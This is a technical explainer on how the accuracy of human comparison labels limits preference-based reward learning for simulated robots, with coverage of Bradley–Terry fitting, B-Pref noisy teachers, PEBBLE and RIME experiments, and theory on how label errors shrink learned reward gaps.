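# How the accuracy of human preference labels limits preference-based reward learning for robot control

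## What is preference-based reward learning, and what counts as an accurate label?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot a task through human comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A computer then uses hundreds or thousands of these choices to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the robot might do. The robot practises until it has a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much of that reward as it can. This practice is ordinary reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical score, except that the score is learned from people's choices.

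Engineers normally write the score by hand, but for some tasks nobody knows how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what function of a robot's sensor readings would measure how well it did. They showed that a neural network could learn the score from human comparisons covering less than 1% of the learner's behaviour. Much of the work on robots still uses their design, with later refinements.

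People who compare clips make mistakes, and the learner has nothing else to check their labels against. Who can do the labelling and how many labels to collect depend partly on how many mistakes the method can tolerate before the robot stops learning the task. Finding that limit requires an exact definition of "mistake", which depends on how the training works.

### The training loop

A common test case is the Walker, a flat two-legged figure in a physics simulator. Its policy reads 24 numbers describing the body and sets six controls. Suppose the aim is to make it walk. Training then goes round a loop, here with the settings that Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used for this task:

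1. The policy acts. It drives the Walker for 20,000 time steps, about 20 attempts, and the computer stores every state and action.
2. A program cuts segments of 50 steps from the store and puts them in pairs. It can pair them at random, or look for pairs on which the current reward model is unsure.
3. A labeller looks at each pair and picks the segment that is closer to walking. Many set-ups also let the labeller call a tie or decline to judge.
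4. The program refits the reward model, a neural network that predicts reward from states and actions, to all the choices so far.
5. The policy trains on the new reward. Its behaviour changes, and the next round of clips shows the changed behaviour.

The labeller can be a person or, as *MAPL* (2026) allows for robot locomotion, another AI model. In most robotics studies, it is a program that derives labels from a known reward, because human labels are too expensive, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes.

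Because of the loop, each label affects which pairs come up for labelling next, since it changes the reward and the reward changes the behaviour that the pairs are drawn from. Labelling also stops well before training does. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Walker policies on ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs. The last round came at step 190,000, and the policy trained for another 310,000 steps with no further corrections to the reward function.

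### From choices to a reward

Step 4 has to turn choices into numbers, although the labeller never gives a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring a segment grows with the reward summed over that segment:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0,a_t^0)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}$$

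Here $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0$ means that the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 0, $\hat r$ is the reward model, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, a logistic function of the difference $\Delta$ between the two sums. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves it unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

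Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until these probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$L=-\left[\,y\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)\right]$$

with $y=1$ if the label picks segment 1, $y=0$ if it picks segment 0, and $y=0.5$ for a tie.

For example, a reward model might predict total rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 for two 50-step segments, or averages of 0.04 and 0.02 per step. The predicted probability of preferring the first segment is then $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If the label is the first segment, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the label is flipped, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. The flip adds 1.0 to the loss, which is exactly the gap between the totals, and the same holds for every pair. With a gap of 5, the loss is 0.007 for the right label and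 5.007 for the flipped one. A wrong label therefore distorts the fit most where the reward model is both confident and correct.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for human error, but it assumes that people often choose wrongly on close pairs and almost never on lopsided ones. Christiano and colleagues thought that people slip at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they modeled one answer in ten as random. With this change, the loss for the flipped label at a gap of 5 is 2.9 instead of 5.0. The published loss for PEBBLE does not include this change.

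### What makes a label right

In simulation, experimenters check labels against the ground-truth reward, which is the task's hand-written reward, hidden from the learner. The correct label picks whichever of the two segments has the higher total ground-truth reward. The Walker's reward comes from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of simulated tasks released for comparing learning algorithms. It combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and, for walking, forward speed.

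Label accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the label marks the segment with the higher ground-truth reward as preferred. The error rate, ε, is one minus the accuracy. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses ε for the probability that a program flips a correct label, which is nearly equal to the error rate when there are many labels.

With two options, the uninformative accuracy is 50%, because a labeller who tosses a coin gets half the pairs right on average and provides no information about the reward. Labels with 0% accuracy are fully informative, since reversing them all would give a perfect data set. But the labels alone don't show that they should be reversed, so the learner would fit a reward that ranks behaviours in the reverse of the true order and train the policy to do as badly as possible. A random answer lowers accuracy half as much as a wrong one, on average.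 If one answer in ten is a coin toss and the rest are correct, the expected error rate is 5%.

### PEBBLE and the two test suites

Most experiments on label accuracy use PEBBLE or a method built on it. Cheng and colleagues used it as their base, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) still builds mainly on it. PEBBLE makes two main changes to the loop.

PEBBLE explores before it collects any labels. An untrained policy only twitches, and clips of twitching are hard to judge and provide little information. So for the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE rewards the policy for reaching novel states. The reward for a state is the logarithm of its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. The first pairs of clips the labeller sees then show a range of movements.

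PEBBLE also learns off-policy, meaning that the policy trains on stored experience from its earlier versions as well as on its most recent experience. This saves simulation time, but the stored rewards came from older reward models, so PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step each time it refits the reward model. Lee and colleagues found that this relabelling alone brought a large improvement on a four-legged walking task. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched a policy trained directly on the ground-truth reward, using 1,400 comparisons whose labels were all correct by construction.

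The tasks nearly always come from two suites. DeepMind Control supplies the locomotion tasks, including the Walker, the running Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a policy's return, the sum of its rewards over an episode, runs from 0 to 1,000. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) supplies the manipulation tasks, 50 jobs for a simulated robot arm such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Its shaped reward rises from 0 to 10 as the arm reaches, grasps and places, but policies are usually scored by success rate, the share of attempts that complete the job. Experimenters therefore grade labels on manipulation tasks by the shaped reward and policies by success rate, while on the Walker they use the same reward function for both.

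Manipulation tasks also take far more labels. Cheng and colleagues used a label budget (the total number of comparisons labelled during training) of 500 to 1,000 for the Walker and 20,000 to 80,000 for hammering in a screw. An error rate that is tolerable for one task at one budget may not be tolerable for another.

In both suites, somebody chose the ground-truth reward, and it can differ from what a person wants. Lee and colleagues trained a Walker directly on the suite's reward, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. Using 200 preference labels of their own, they trained it to walk on both. The reward can also change between versions of a suite, as McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+*, where they describe how a new set of reward functions overwrote Meta-World's original ones without documentation. For the task of picking up an object and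 placing it, the top reward per step fell from around 1,200 to 10, and the multi-task learning algorithms they tested did better on the new set. The correct label for the same pair of clips could therefore have differed before and after the change.

### Labels, reward model and policy

Label accuracy is a property of the training data. The quality of the learned reward and the robot's walking performance are measured separately, but people often cite results for one of these three as if they established another.

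A reward model's accuracy is the share of new pairs, not used in fitting, that it ranks the same way as the ground-truth reward. It can exceed the accuracy of the labels, because a single function has to fit them all and scattered errors tend to cancel. It can also be lower, for instance if there are few labels or the new pairs show unfamiliar behaviour. It is hard to measure with real labels, because labels held back for testing contain errors at the same rate as the rest. Christiano and colleagues held back 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, to check each network's fit. If such labels are 80% accurate, a perfect reward model will agree with only about 80% of them.

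A policy's return is its score on the ground-truth reward after it has trained on the learned reward. To compare results across tasks, the benchmark *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the normalised return, which divides this score by the return of a policy trained directly on the ground-truth reward. A value of 1.0 means that the two policies score equally well. *B-Pref* takes the ratio at the end of training. Metcalf and colleagues use the same name for the ratio averaged over the whole of training, which gives a different number.

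Correct labels do not guarantee a good policy. Cheng and colleagues found that PEBBLE, trained on error-free labels, pressed the button in 100% of attempts but hammered in the screw in only 37%, averaged over five runs. One possible reason is that the labels cover the wrong behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their error-free labels at the start of training, the result on the video game Pong was sometimes an agent that avoided losing points but never scored. Another possible reason is that the labels compare whole segments, while the policy trains on rewards for single steps. A reward model can rank segments well and still assign reward to the wrong steps within them. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch severely limits policy learning. Their method updates the policy from whole segments and did better than existing methods on simulated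 locomotion and manipulation.

Weak agreement with the ground-truth labels does not always lead to a worse policy. On a running task, the majority choice of a crowd matched the ground-truth label on 58% of the first round's pairs, yet Metcalf and colleagues measured a normalised return of 1.01 from the crowd's labels and 0.96 from the ground-truth labels. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the policies had trained on those labels for only 20,000 steps. Some of the mismatches were also probably ties rather than wrong picks, since the crowd could call ties and the ground-truth labels never included them.

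In this report, "collapse" means that return or success drops below half of what the same method reaches with the most accurate labels tested at the same label budget. For example, a Walker that reaches a return of 900 with perfect labels has collapsed if its return is below 450. The threshold is relative because some tasks are only half learned even with perfect labels, so a fixed score would be a poor test of whether bad labels have ruined the training. One half is a convention, and it works better for some tasks than for others. For PEBBLE on the hammering task, the threshold would be about 19% success, but the standard deviation between runs was already 45 percentage points with perfect labels, so a handful of runs could fall on either side of it by chance.

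## How do researchers build a labeller who is wrong a known share of the time?

Researchers take a scripted teacher, a program that derives its labels from the ground-truth reward, and make it give some wrong answers on purpose. Scripted teachers do the labelling in most robotics studies.

An experimenter can set a scripted teacher's accuracy to 80%, for example, by changing one number, then repeat the training with new random seeds and score the finished policy on the same reward that produced the labels. Researchers can't set a human labeller's error rate, and they can't measure it exactly because they can't check the labels against the reward the person has in mind.

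Simulated labellers also save time. In their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained five methods on six tasks at five error rates, ten times each, for a total of 1,500 training runs. Many of those runs used 20,000 labels or more. Even at three seconds a pair, a person would need almost 17 hours to label 20,000 pairs for a single run. Studies with people are therefore small. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records on robots that learn from human feedback and kept 20, all with real participants. They list ten of these as pilot studies with fewer than 25 people.

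### The B-Pref teachers

Most scripted teachers that make errors come from the benchmark B-Pref. Lee and colleagues wrote a ten-line procedure with five settings, which handles each pair as follows:

1. **Skip.** If even the better segment has a total reward below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher gives no label. This imitates a person who sees two clips with nothing useful in either.
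2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the teacher calls the segments equal, and the label is 0.5.
3. **Choice.** Otherwise, the teacher draws a preference at random, with a probability that depends on the rewards.
4. **Slip.** With probability ε, the teacher then reports the opposite of what it drew.

The probability in the choice step is a Bradley–Terry model with two extra settings:

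$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,(r_t^1-r_t^0)\right)}$$

Here $r_t^i$ is the ground-truth reward at step $t$ of segment $i$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The setting β controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher total. At β = 0 it chooses between the segments at random, and in the limit of infinite β it always picks the one with the higher total. The setting γ controls the weight of early steps, which count the same as later ones at γ = 1 and less when γ is below 1.

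Lee and colleagues then defined an error-free teacher, called the oracle, and five variants that each change one thing about it, so that experimenters can see the effect of each change separately.

| Teacher | Setting that differs from the oracle | Can it pick the worse segment? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none (β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds) | no |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | yes, mostly on close pairs |
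| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | yes, equally often on all pairs |
| Short-sighted ("Myopic") | γ = 0.9 | yes, if the ending misrepresents the whole |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ above 0 | no |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ above 0 | no |

The short-sighted teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment about 65% of the total weight. It can therefore prefer a segment in which the Walker falls over and gets up just before the end to one in which the Walker walks steadily and stumbles at the end. No setting specifies how often these errors occur, so the experimenter has to count them afterwards.

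Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment, because tasks have different reward scales and a fixed value would not suit them all. When a Walker's return is 500 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 25, so the Equal teacher calls a tie if the two totals differ by less than 2.5. When the return reaches 900, that threshold rises to 4.5.

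### Stochastic errors and mistakes

The stochastic teacher and the mistake teacher both sometimes pick the worse segment, but only the stochastic teacher's chance of error depends on how close the two segments are. With β = 1, it errs with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$ on a pair whose total rewards differ by Δ, while the mistake teacher errs with probability ε on every pair.

| Difference in total reward | Stochastic, β = 1 | The same pair after dividing all rewards by 10 | Mistake, ε = 0.1 |
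|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 38% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 27% | 10% |

Dividing all rewards by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best, but a stochastic teacher who was nearly always right on pairs with very different total rewards will now often be wrong on them. Reward scale also differs between test suites. A 50-step Walker segment can total at most 50, while a 25-step segment on a Meta-World task that gives up to 10 per step can total 250, so β = 1 will tend to produce more accurate labels on Meta-World. The error rate can also drift during training, because clips have similar totals when the policy has barely learned to stand and very different totals when it sometimes walks and sometimes falls.

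So "β = 1" does not specify an accuracy. An experimenter who wants a stochastic teacher with 80% accuracy has to adjust β until 20% of the teacher's labels are wrong, and recheck the error rate as the policy improves.

Stochastic labels also contain information that error-free labels lack. If a teacher prefers one kind of segment to another 73% of the time, the gap in reward must be about 1, whereas an oracle prefers it every time whether the gap is 1 or 10. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* cites earlier arguments that this lack of noise can make true preferences harder to learn. The reward model's loss function also assumes exactly this stochastic kind of error, so a study that uses only stochastic teachers tests a method on the errors it was designed for. The mistake teacher is a harder test in that respect.

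Researchers still use B-Pref as the template for simulating imperfect labellers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts B-Pref's five imperfect teachers to simulated users who rate single segments as good or bad. Each user gives a segment a score between 0 and 1 and calls it good if the score is above 0.5. For every label, the program draws one of the five kinds of imperfection at random. The milder of two noise levels alters 16% of the labels, and the stronger one alters 28%. These percentages are not error rates, because a skip deletes the label and a tie replaces it with 0.5.

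The adaptation also shows how β can mislead. At the milder level, Kim and colleagues kept β = 1 for the stochastic ratings, so the chance of a "good" rating is $1/(1+e^{-(S-0.5)})$, where $S$ is the score. Since $S$ lies between 0 and 1, this chance ranges only from 38% to 62%, and even the best possible segment gets a "bad" rating 38% of the time. Only a fifth of the labels are stochastic, but they must account for about half or more of the altered ones.

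### Error levels and label budgets

What researchers can learn from a study depends first on which error rates it covers. Lee and colleagues tested the mistake teacher only at 10%, which is enough to find out whether errors do harm but not the rate at which learning collapses. Cheng and colleagues tested five rates up to 30% on all six tasks, and rates up to 50% on two of them.

Their main comparison has a confound, however. They raised the label budget along with the error rate:

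| Task | Labels at error rates below 20% | At 20% and 25% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Button Press, Sweep Into | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

The number of labels rises along with the error rate here, and the extra labels partly make up for the extra errors. On Walker, a 10% error rate means about 450 right labels and 50 wrong ones, while a 30% rate means about 700 right and 300 wrong, so right labels outnumber wrong ones by about 400 in both cases. On Hammer, that surplus doubles from 16,000 at 10% to 32,000 at 30%. This count is crude, but it makes clear that the learning curves understate the harm done by errors.

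Changing the label budget along with the error rate can even reverse the conclusion about whether a method collapses. In additional experiments with PEBBLE on the Walker, Cheng and colleagues measured a return of 749 at 10% error with 500 labels, so the collapse line for that budget is about 375. At 30% error with the same budget, the return was 230, which is below the line, so PEBBLE collapses. With 1,000 labels, the return at 30% error was 431, and someone who compared that with 749 would wrongly conclude that PEBBLE degrades but does not collapse.

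Cheng and colleagues designed the comparison to test whether RIME, their method for filtering out suspect labels, beats its rivals. It still serves that purpose because all methods had the same budget at each error rate. The curves mislead only readers who compare one method's results at error rates from 10% to 30%.

### Pairs, ties and repeated runs

The choice of pairs also affects label accuracy. Lee and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used disagreement sampling in their main comparisons. The program draws a large batch of random pairs, uses three separately initialised reward networks to predict which segment in each pair is better, and sends the teacher the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If a fraction $p$ of the networks votes for one segment, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when they split evenly.

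When the reward model is uncertain about a pair, the two options tend to be close in quality. On the Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that selecting pairs by the reward model's uncertainty produced more ties than selecting them at random, and also better policies. A stochastic teacher makes more errors on closer pairs, so the same β gives less accurate labels under disagreement sampling than under random sampling. A mistake teacher's error rate stays the same, but more of its errors fall on pairs where the wrong choice is only slightly worse. The error rate that a method tolerates may therefore depend on how pairs are selected.

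Ties raise a similar problem because B-Pref's mistake teacher never calls one. Some of its errors therefore concern segments that are almost equally good, and flipping those labels probably does little damage. If the teacher could call ties, every remaining error would be on a pair with a clear answer, and the same error rate would do more harm. Calling ties may also help by itself. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE's average return on the Quadruped was 620 with the oracle, 743 with the Equal teacher and 776 with the Skip teacher. With five runs each, these gaps could be due to chance. But Lee and colleagues also found the Equal and Skip teachers more useful than the oracle on this task, so a perfectly accurate labeller is not necessarily the most useful one.

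The return of 230 at 30% error is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 172. Five runs are too few to show a collapse clearly, because the 95% confidence interval for the mean goes from about 17 to 444, which includes the collapse line at 375. Ten runs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 107 and 353, and the collapse would be fairly clear.

The way a study averages its runs can also hide the effect of wrong labels. Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean of ten runs, which discards the best and worst quarters and is a stable measure for ranking algorithms. But if wrong labels make two runs in ten fail completely and leave the others alone, the interquartile mean will barely move, even though those two failures are the important result for someone who has to train one robot. Averaging over error rates hides even more. Cheng and colleagues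 summarise PEBBLE on the Walker as 692, a mean over five error rates and two budgets, so readers can't tell from it how performance declines as the error rate rises.

### Ceiling and floor

A return of 450 is hard to interpret without knowing what return a policy would reach with perfect information and with none. The usual upper baseline is a policy trained directly on the ground-truth reward, whose return is the denominator of the normalised return. Comparing against it separates the harm done by labels from the difficulty of the task. A second upper baseline uses the same preference-learning method with error-free labels, which separates the harm done by wrong labels from the limits of the method.

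The natural floor for comparison is the return from the same method trained on random labels. Few studies report it, but Cheng and colleagues ran RIME on the Walker with a 50% error rate, which is equivalent. The returns were 145 with 5,000 labels and 217 with 10,000, so training on labels that contain no information still produces some return. PEBBLE's 230 at 30% error may be hardly better than that. The comparison is loose because the budgets differ and because RIME first trains its reward model to give novel states high rewards, which could raise or lower its return with random labels.

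A high floor inflates normalised return. If the ceiling is 900 and the floor is 200, a policy with a return of 450 has a normalised return of 0.5 but has covered only 36% of the distance from floor to ceiling.

Training on a constant reward gives another performance floor. Because this reward favours no behaviour over any other, whatever the policy achieves must come from the algorithm and the data. Coin-toss labels usually still produce a reward function that favours some behaviours, although arbitrarily, and training pushes the policy towards them.

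### When the reward hardly matters

That floor can be very high in offline learning, where the policy trains only on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the reward at every step with zero or the dataset's average reward in 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard public collection. On many of these datasets, the policies did about as well as with the true reward.

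This undermines experiments on reward learning. Shin and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons with error-free labels, and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. The last column below gives their constant-reward results on the same scale.

| Recorded behaviour | Reward learned from comparisons | Constant reward |
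|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, recorded under several policies | 98 | 108 |
| Ball moving between random points in a medium-sized maze | 86 | −16 |

Given the 108, the hopper's score of 98 does not show that preference learning succeeded. Another score near 100 with 30% of the labels wrong would not show robustness to errors either, because the labels might have contributed nothing. In the maze, however, a good score does require a good reward.

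Shin and colleagues turned this into a test. They compared the true-reward policy with three uninformed baselines (constant reward, zero reward and a random policy). They then divided its lead over the best baseline by its lead over the worst, and kept the five of the 17 datasets where this ratio reached about 20%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the borderline cases are uncertain.

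Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) explained the effect in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On several Hopper and Walker datasets, the policies still performed well, and some beat those trained on the true reward.

Their explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to actions that lead away from the recorded data, because the data don't show what happens there. The recordings are also often biased towards good behaviour. A hopper recording, for example, stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the ones in which it stayed up. A policy trained to stay within the recorded data for as long as possible will therefore learn not to fall, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this tendency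 a "survival instinct" and proved that it yields a nearly optimal policy if the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the bias in the data is strong enough.

They found something similar on 15 Meta-World tasks. Their recordings came from scripted controllers, most with added noise, and ended early only if the arm succeeded. When trained on wrong rewards, the two most clearly pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat plain imitation of the recordings.

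The effect was weaker on Cheetah, where all recordings last 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. With wrong rewards, most policies there at best imitated the data. The reward also mattered more when the recordings came from a mixture of policies, because there are then many ways to stay within the data and only some of them are good.

The two studies seem to disagree on this last point. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one on data from a mixture of policies. The hopper recordings in the table above are data of this kind, yet Shin and colleagues found no loss from a constant reward on them. The algorithm is a likely reason, because Shin and colleagues used one that reduces to imitation when the reward is zero. If it gains little over imitation even with the true reward, removing the reward will barely lower its performance. Insensitivity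 to reward thus depends on both the dataset and the algorithm, and researchers have to measure it for the combination they use.

The negated reward is the most worrying case for label accuracy because labels with 0% accuracy produce roughly that reward. On some of these datasets, even such labels could therefore lead to a good policy, and an experimenter who looked only at the return would conclude that accuracy doesn't matter. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control. Kim and colleagues trained offline on a mixture of D4RL recordings and report that their method keeps its advantage when noise alters 28% of the labels. The policy baselines they list are other ways of handling several users' labels. None is a policy trained on a constant reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance under noise comes from the recordings.

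PEBBLE and RIME are less exposed to this problem because their policies act in the simulator and can try unfamiliar behaviour. DeepMind Control episodes also have a fixed length, so a Walker gains no extra steps by staying upright. The returns of 145 and 217 from coin-toss labels suggest that researchers still need to measure the floor for these methods.

### A specification

A sound experiment on label accuracy would have these features:

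- **Errors:** a mistake teacher at error rates of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, with a record of the accuracy actually reached, both overall and by the size of the reward gap. Any other kind of error is compared at the same measured accuracy.
- **Budget:** the same number of labels at every error rate, and a repeat of the whole series with a second budget.
- **Pairs:** one selection rule throughout, and a check with random pairs.
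- **Ties:** a stated rule for ties and skips, including whether they count towards the budget and the accuracy.
- **Baselines:** policies trained on the ground-truth reward and on a constant reward. The 0% and 50% error rates supply the other ceiling and floor.
- **Measurements:** the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of correctly labelled pairs, and the policy's return or success rate in every single run.
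- **Runs:** at least ten per condition, and more near the point of collapse.

For one method on one task, this comes to 120 runs with labels and 20 without. Cheng and colleagues used 50 runs per method and task in their main comparison.

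## What does theory predict as label accuracy falls towards chance?

If errors are uniform, meaning that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong (as with B-Pref's mistake teacher), theory predicts that enough labels will identify the right ranking at any accuracy above 50%. Each label carries less information as accuracy falls, so the learner needs more of them, and the number it needs grows without limit as accuracy approaches 50%. If a robot fails to learn at 70% accuracy, either it had too few labels or some other assumption of the theory did not hold.

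### The coin-toss equivalence

Under uniform error, a labeller with accuracy $p$ is equivalent to one who knows the answer for a fraction $2p-1$ of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest. Half the guesses are right on average, so the total accuracy is $(2p-1)+\tfrac12(2-2p)=p$. An accuracy of 80% is therefore equivalent to guessing on 40% of the pairs, and an accuracy of 70% to guessing on 60%.

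Nobody can distinguish the two labellers by their labels, because both give each answer with the same probability on every pair. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use the coin-toss version to model paid annotators as either paying attention or picking at random.

At an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the share of real answers is $1-2\varepsilon$. This share falls twice as fast as accuracy and appears in nearly every result below.

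### What flips do to the reward gaps

Suppose that a labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 0 with probability $q$ before any flips. After flips at rate ε, the probability becomes

$$q'=(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon(1-q)=(1-2\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q'-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)(q-\tfrac12)$. Flips therefore pull every preference towards 50%, but the majority choice stays the same as long as ε is below 50%. At 30% error, a 100% preference becomes 70%, and a 73% preference becomes 59%. At 50% error, every preference becomes 50%, and above 50% error the majority choice reverses.

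*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved that, for any task with two possible labels, random flips change only the probability threshold at which the best classifier should switch its answer. If both labels flip equally often, the threshold stays at one half.

The sizes of the reward gaps do change. The Bradley–Terry model converts a probability into a gap by the formula $\ln(q'/(1-q'))$. An oracle always prefers the better segment, so nothing in its labels limits the gap. With flips, the better segment wins only a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the time, which caps the gap at $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. If the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model before the flips, gaps of 1 and 5 shrink as follows:

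| Error rate | Cap on the gap | A gap of 1 becomes | A gap of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.78 | 2.14 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Small gaps shrink to roughly $1-2\varepsilon$ times their original size, while the cap limits large ones. At 30% error, a gap that was five times as large as another can end up only about twice as large.

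Label errors that distort the learned rewards but preserve their order do no harm in some uses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a chatbot's reward model only needs to order answers correctly, because the best of several answers stays the best under any transformation that preserves order. A robot's policy, however, maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, so the sizes of the rewards also matter. Suppose three kinds of segment are worth 0, 1 and 10. An episode with one 10 and one 0 beats an episode with two 1s. If the learned values are 0, 1 and 1.1, the order of the segments is still right, but the second episode now wins. Flipped labels cause this kind of distortion because they compress large gaps the most.

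An experiment on text shows both effects. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell to chance only at 50%. The average reward gap shrank much sooner, halving at about 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula for small gaps predicts halving at 25%. A reward model's pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much its rewards have shrunk.

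### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Flips preserve the majority on each pair, but the standard training method can still get the ranking wrong, even with unlimited labels, because flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose segment A leads B by 1 in reward and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. At 30% error, the labels imply gaps of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.63. The first two add up to 0.75 rather than 0.63, so no reward function matches all three.

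Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the labels, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, showed that this model can put two items in the wrong order even when the majority is right on every pair. In Xing's example, the labeller pays more attention to some pairs than to others.

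Uniform errors can have the same effect if some pairs are much more common than others. For example, a mistake teacher with a 30% error rate might compare four segments, A to D, ordered from best to worst. The data contain many comparisons of A with B, A with D and C with D, but few of B with C. In each of the common pairs, the better segment wins 70% of the time, so its fitted reward is 0.85 higher. B and D are therefore both 0.85 below A, and C is level with A because it is 0.85 above D. This ranks C above B, although B is better and wins 70% of their few direct comparisons.

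This reversal happens if comparisons of B with C are less than about 30% as common as each of the others. At a 10% error rate, the threshold drops to about 16%. The reversal can't happen with error-free labels, because the gap between A and D then has no cap. The example doesn't show how often such reversals occur in practice, because it gives every segment its own score, whereas a neural network has to score similar segments alike.

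If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit preserves the correct order of segments because it ranks them by their number of wins. It also preserves the order if the learner corrects its loss for a known error rate. The claim that 50% is the only threshold therefore applies to the information in the labels, which a learner can use only with a suitable method.

The Bradley–Terry model can also rank policies in the wrong order when every label is correct. *AnyRank* (2026), which compares robot policies by their individual attempts, gives an example in which one policy scores 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while a better policy scores 0.85 on average. The first policy wins about 70% of the comparisons, so the model ranks it first.

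### What an inaccurate label is worth

There are two standard ways to convert inaccurate labels into an equivalent number of clean ones. The first comes from information theory. A clean answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit, which is enough to halve a set of candidate reward functions. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, it carries at most

$$1-H(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

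bits. The second way is to multiply the number of labels by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

| Error rate | Bits per label | $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ | 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 531 or 640 clean labels |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 278 or 360 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 119 or 160 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 29 or 40 |

1,000 labels at 70% accuracy are worth 119 clean labels by the first rule and 160 by the second. Both numbers are well below the 400 real answers in the coin-toss picture, where the other 600 labels are guesses. If the guesses were marked, the learner could delete them and keep 400 clean labels. Most of the loss beyond those 600 labels occurs because the guesses are not marked.

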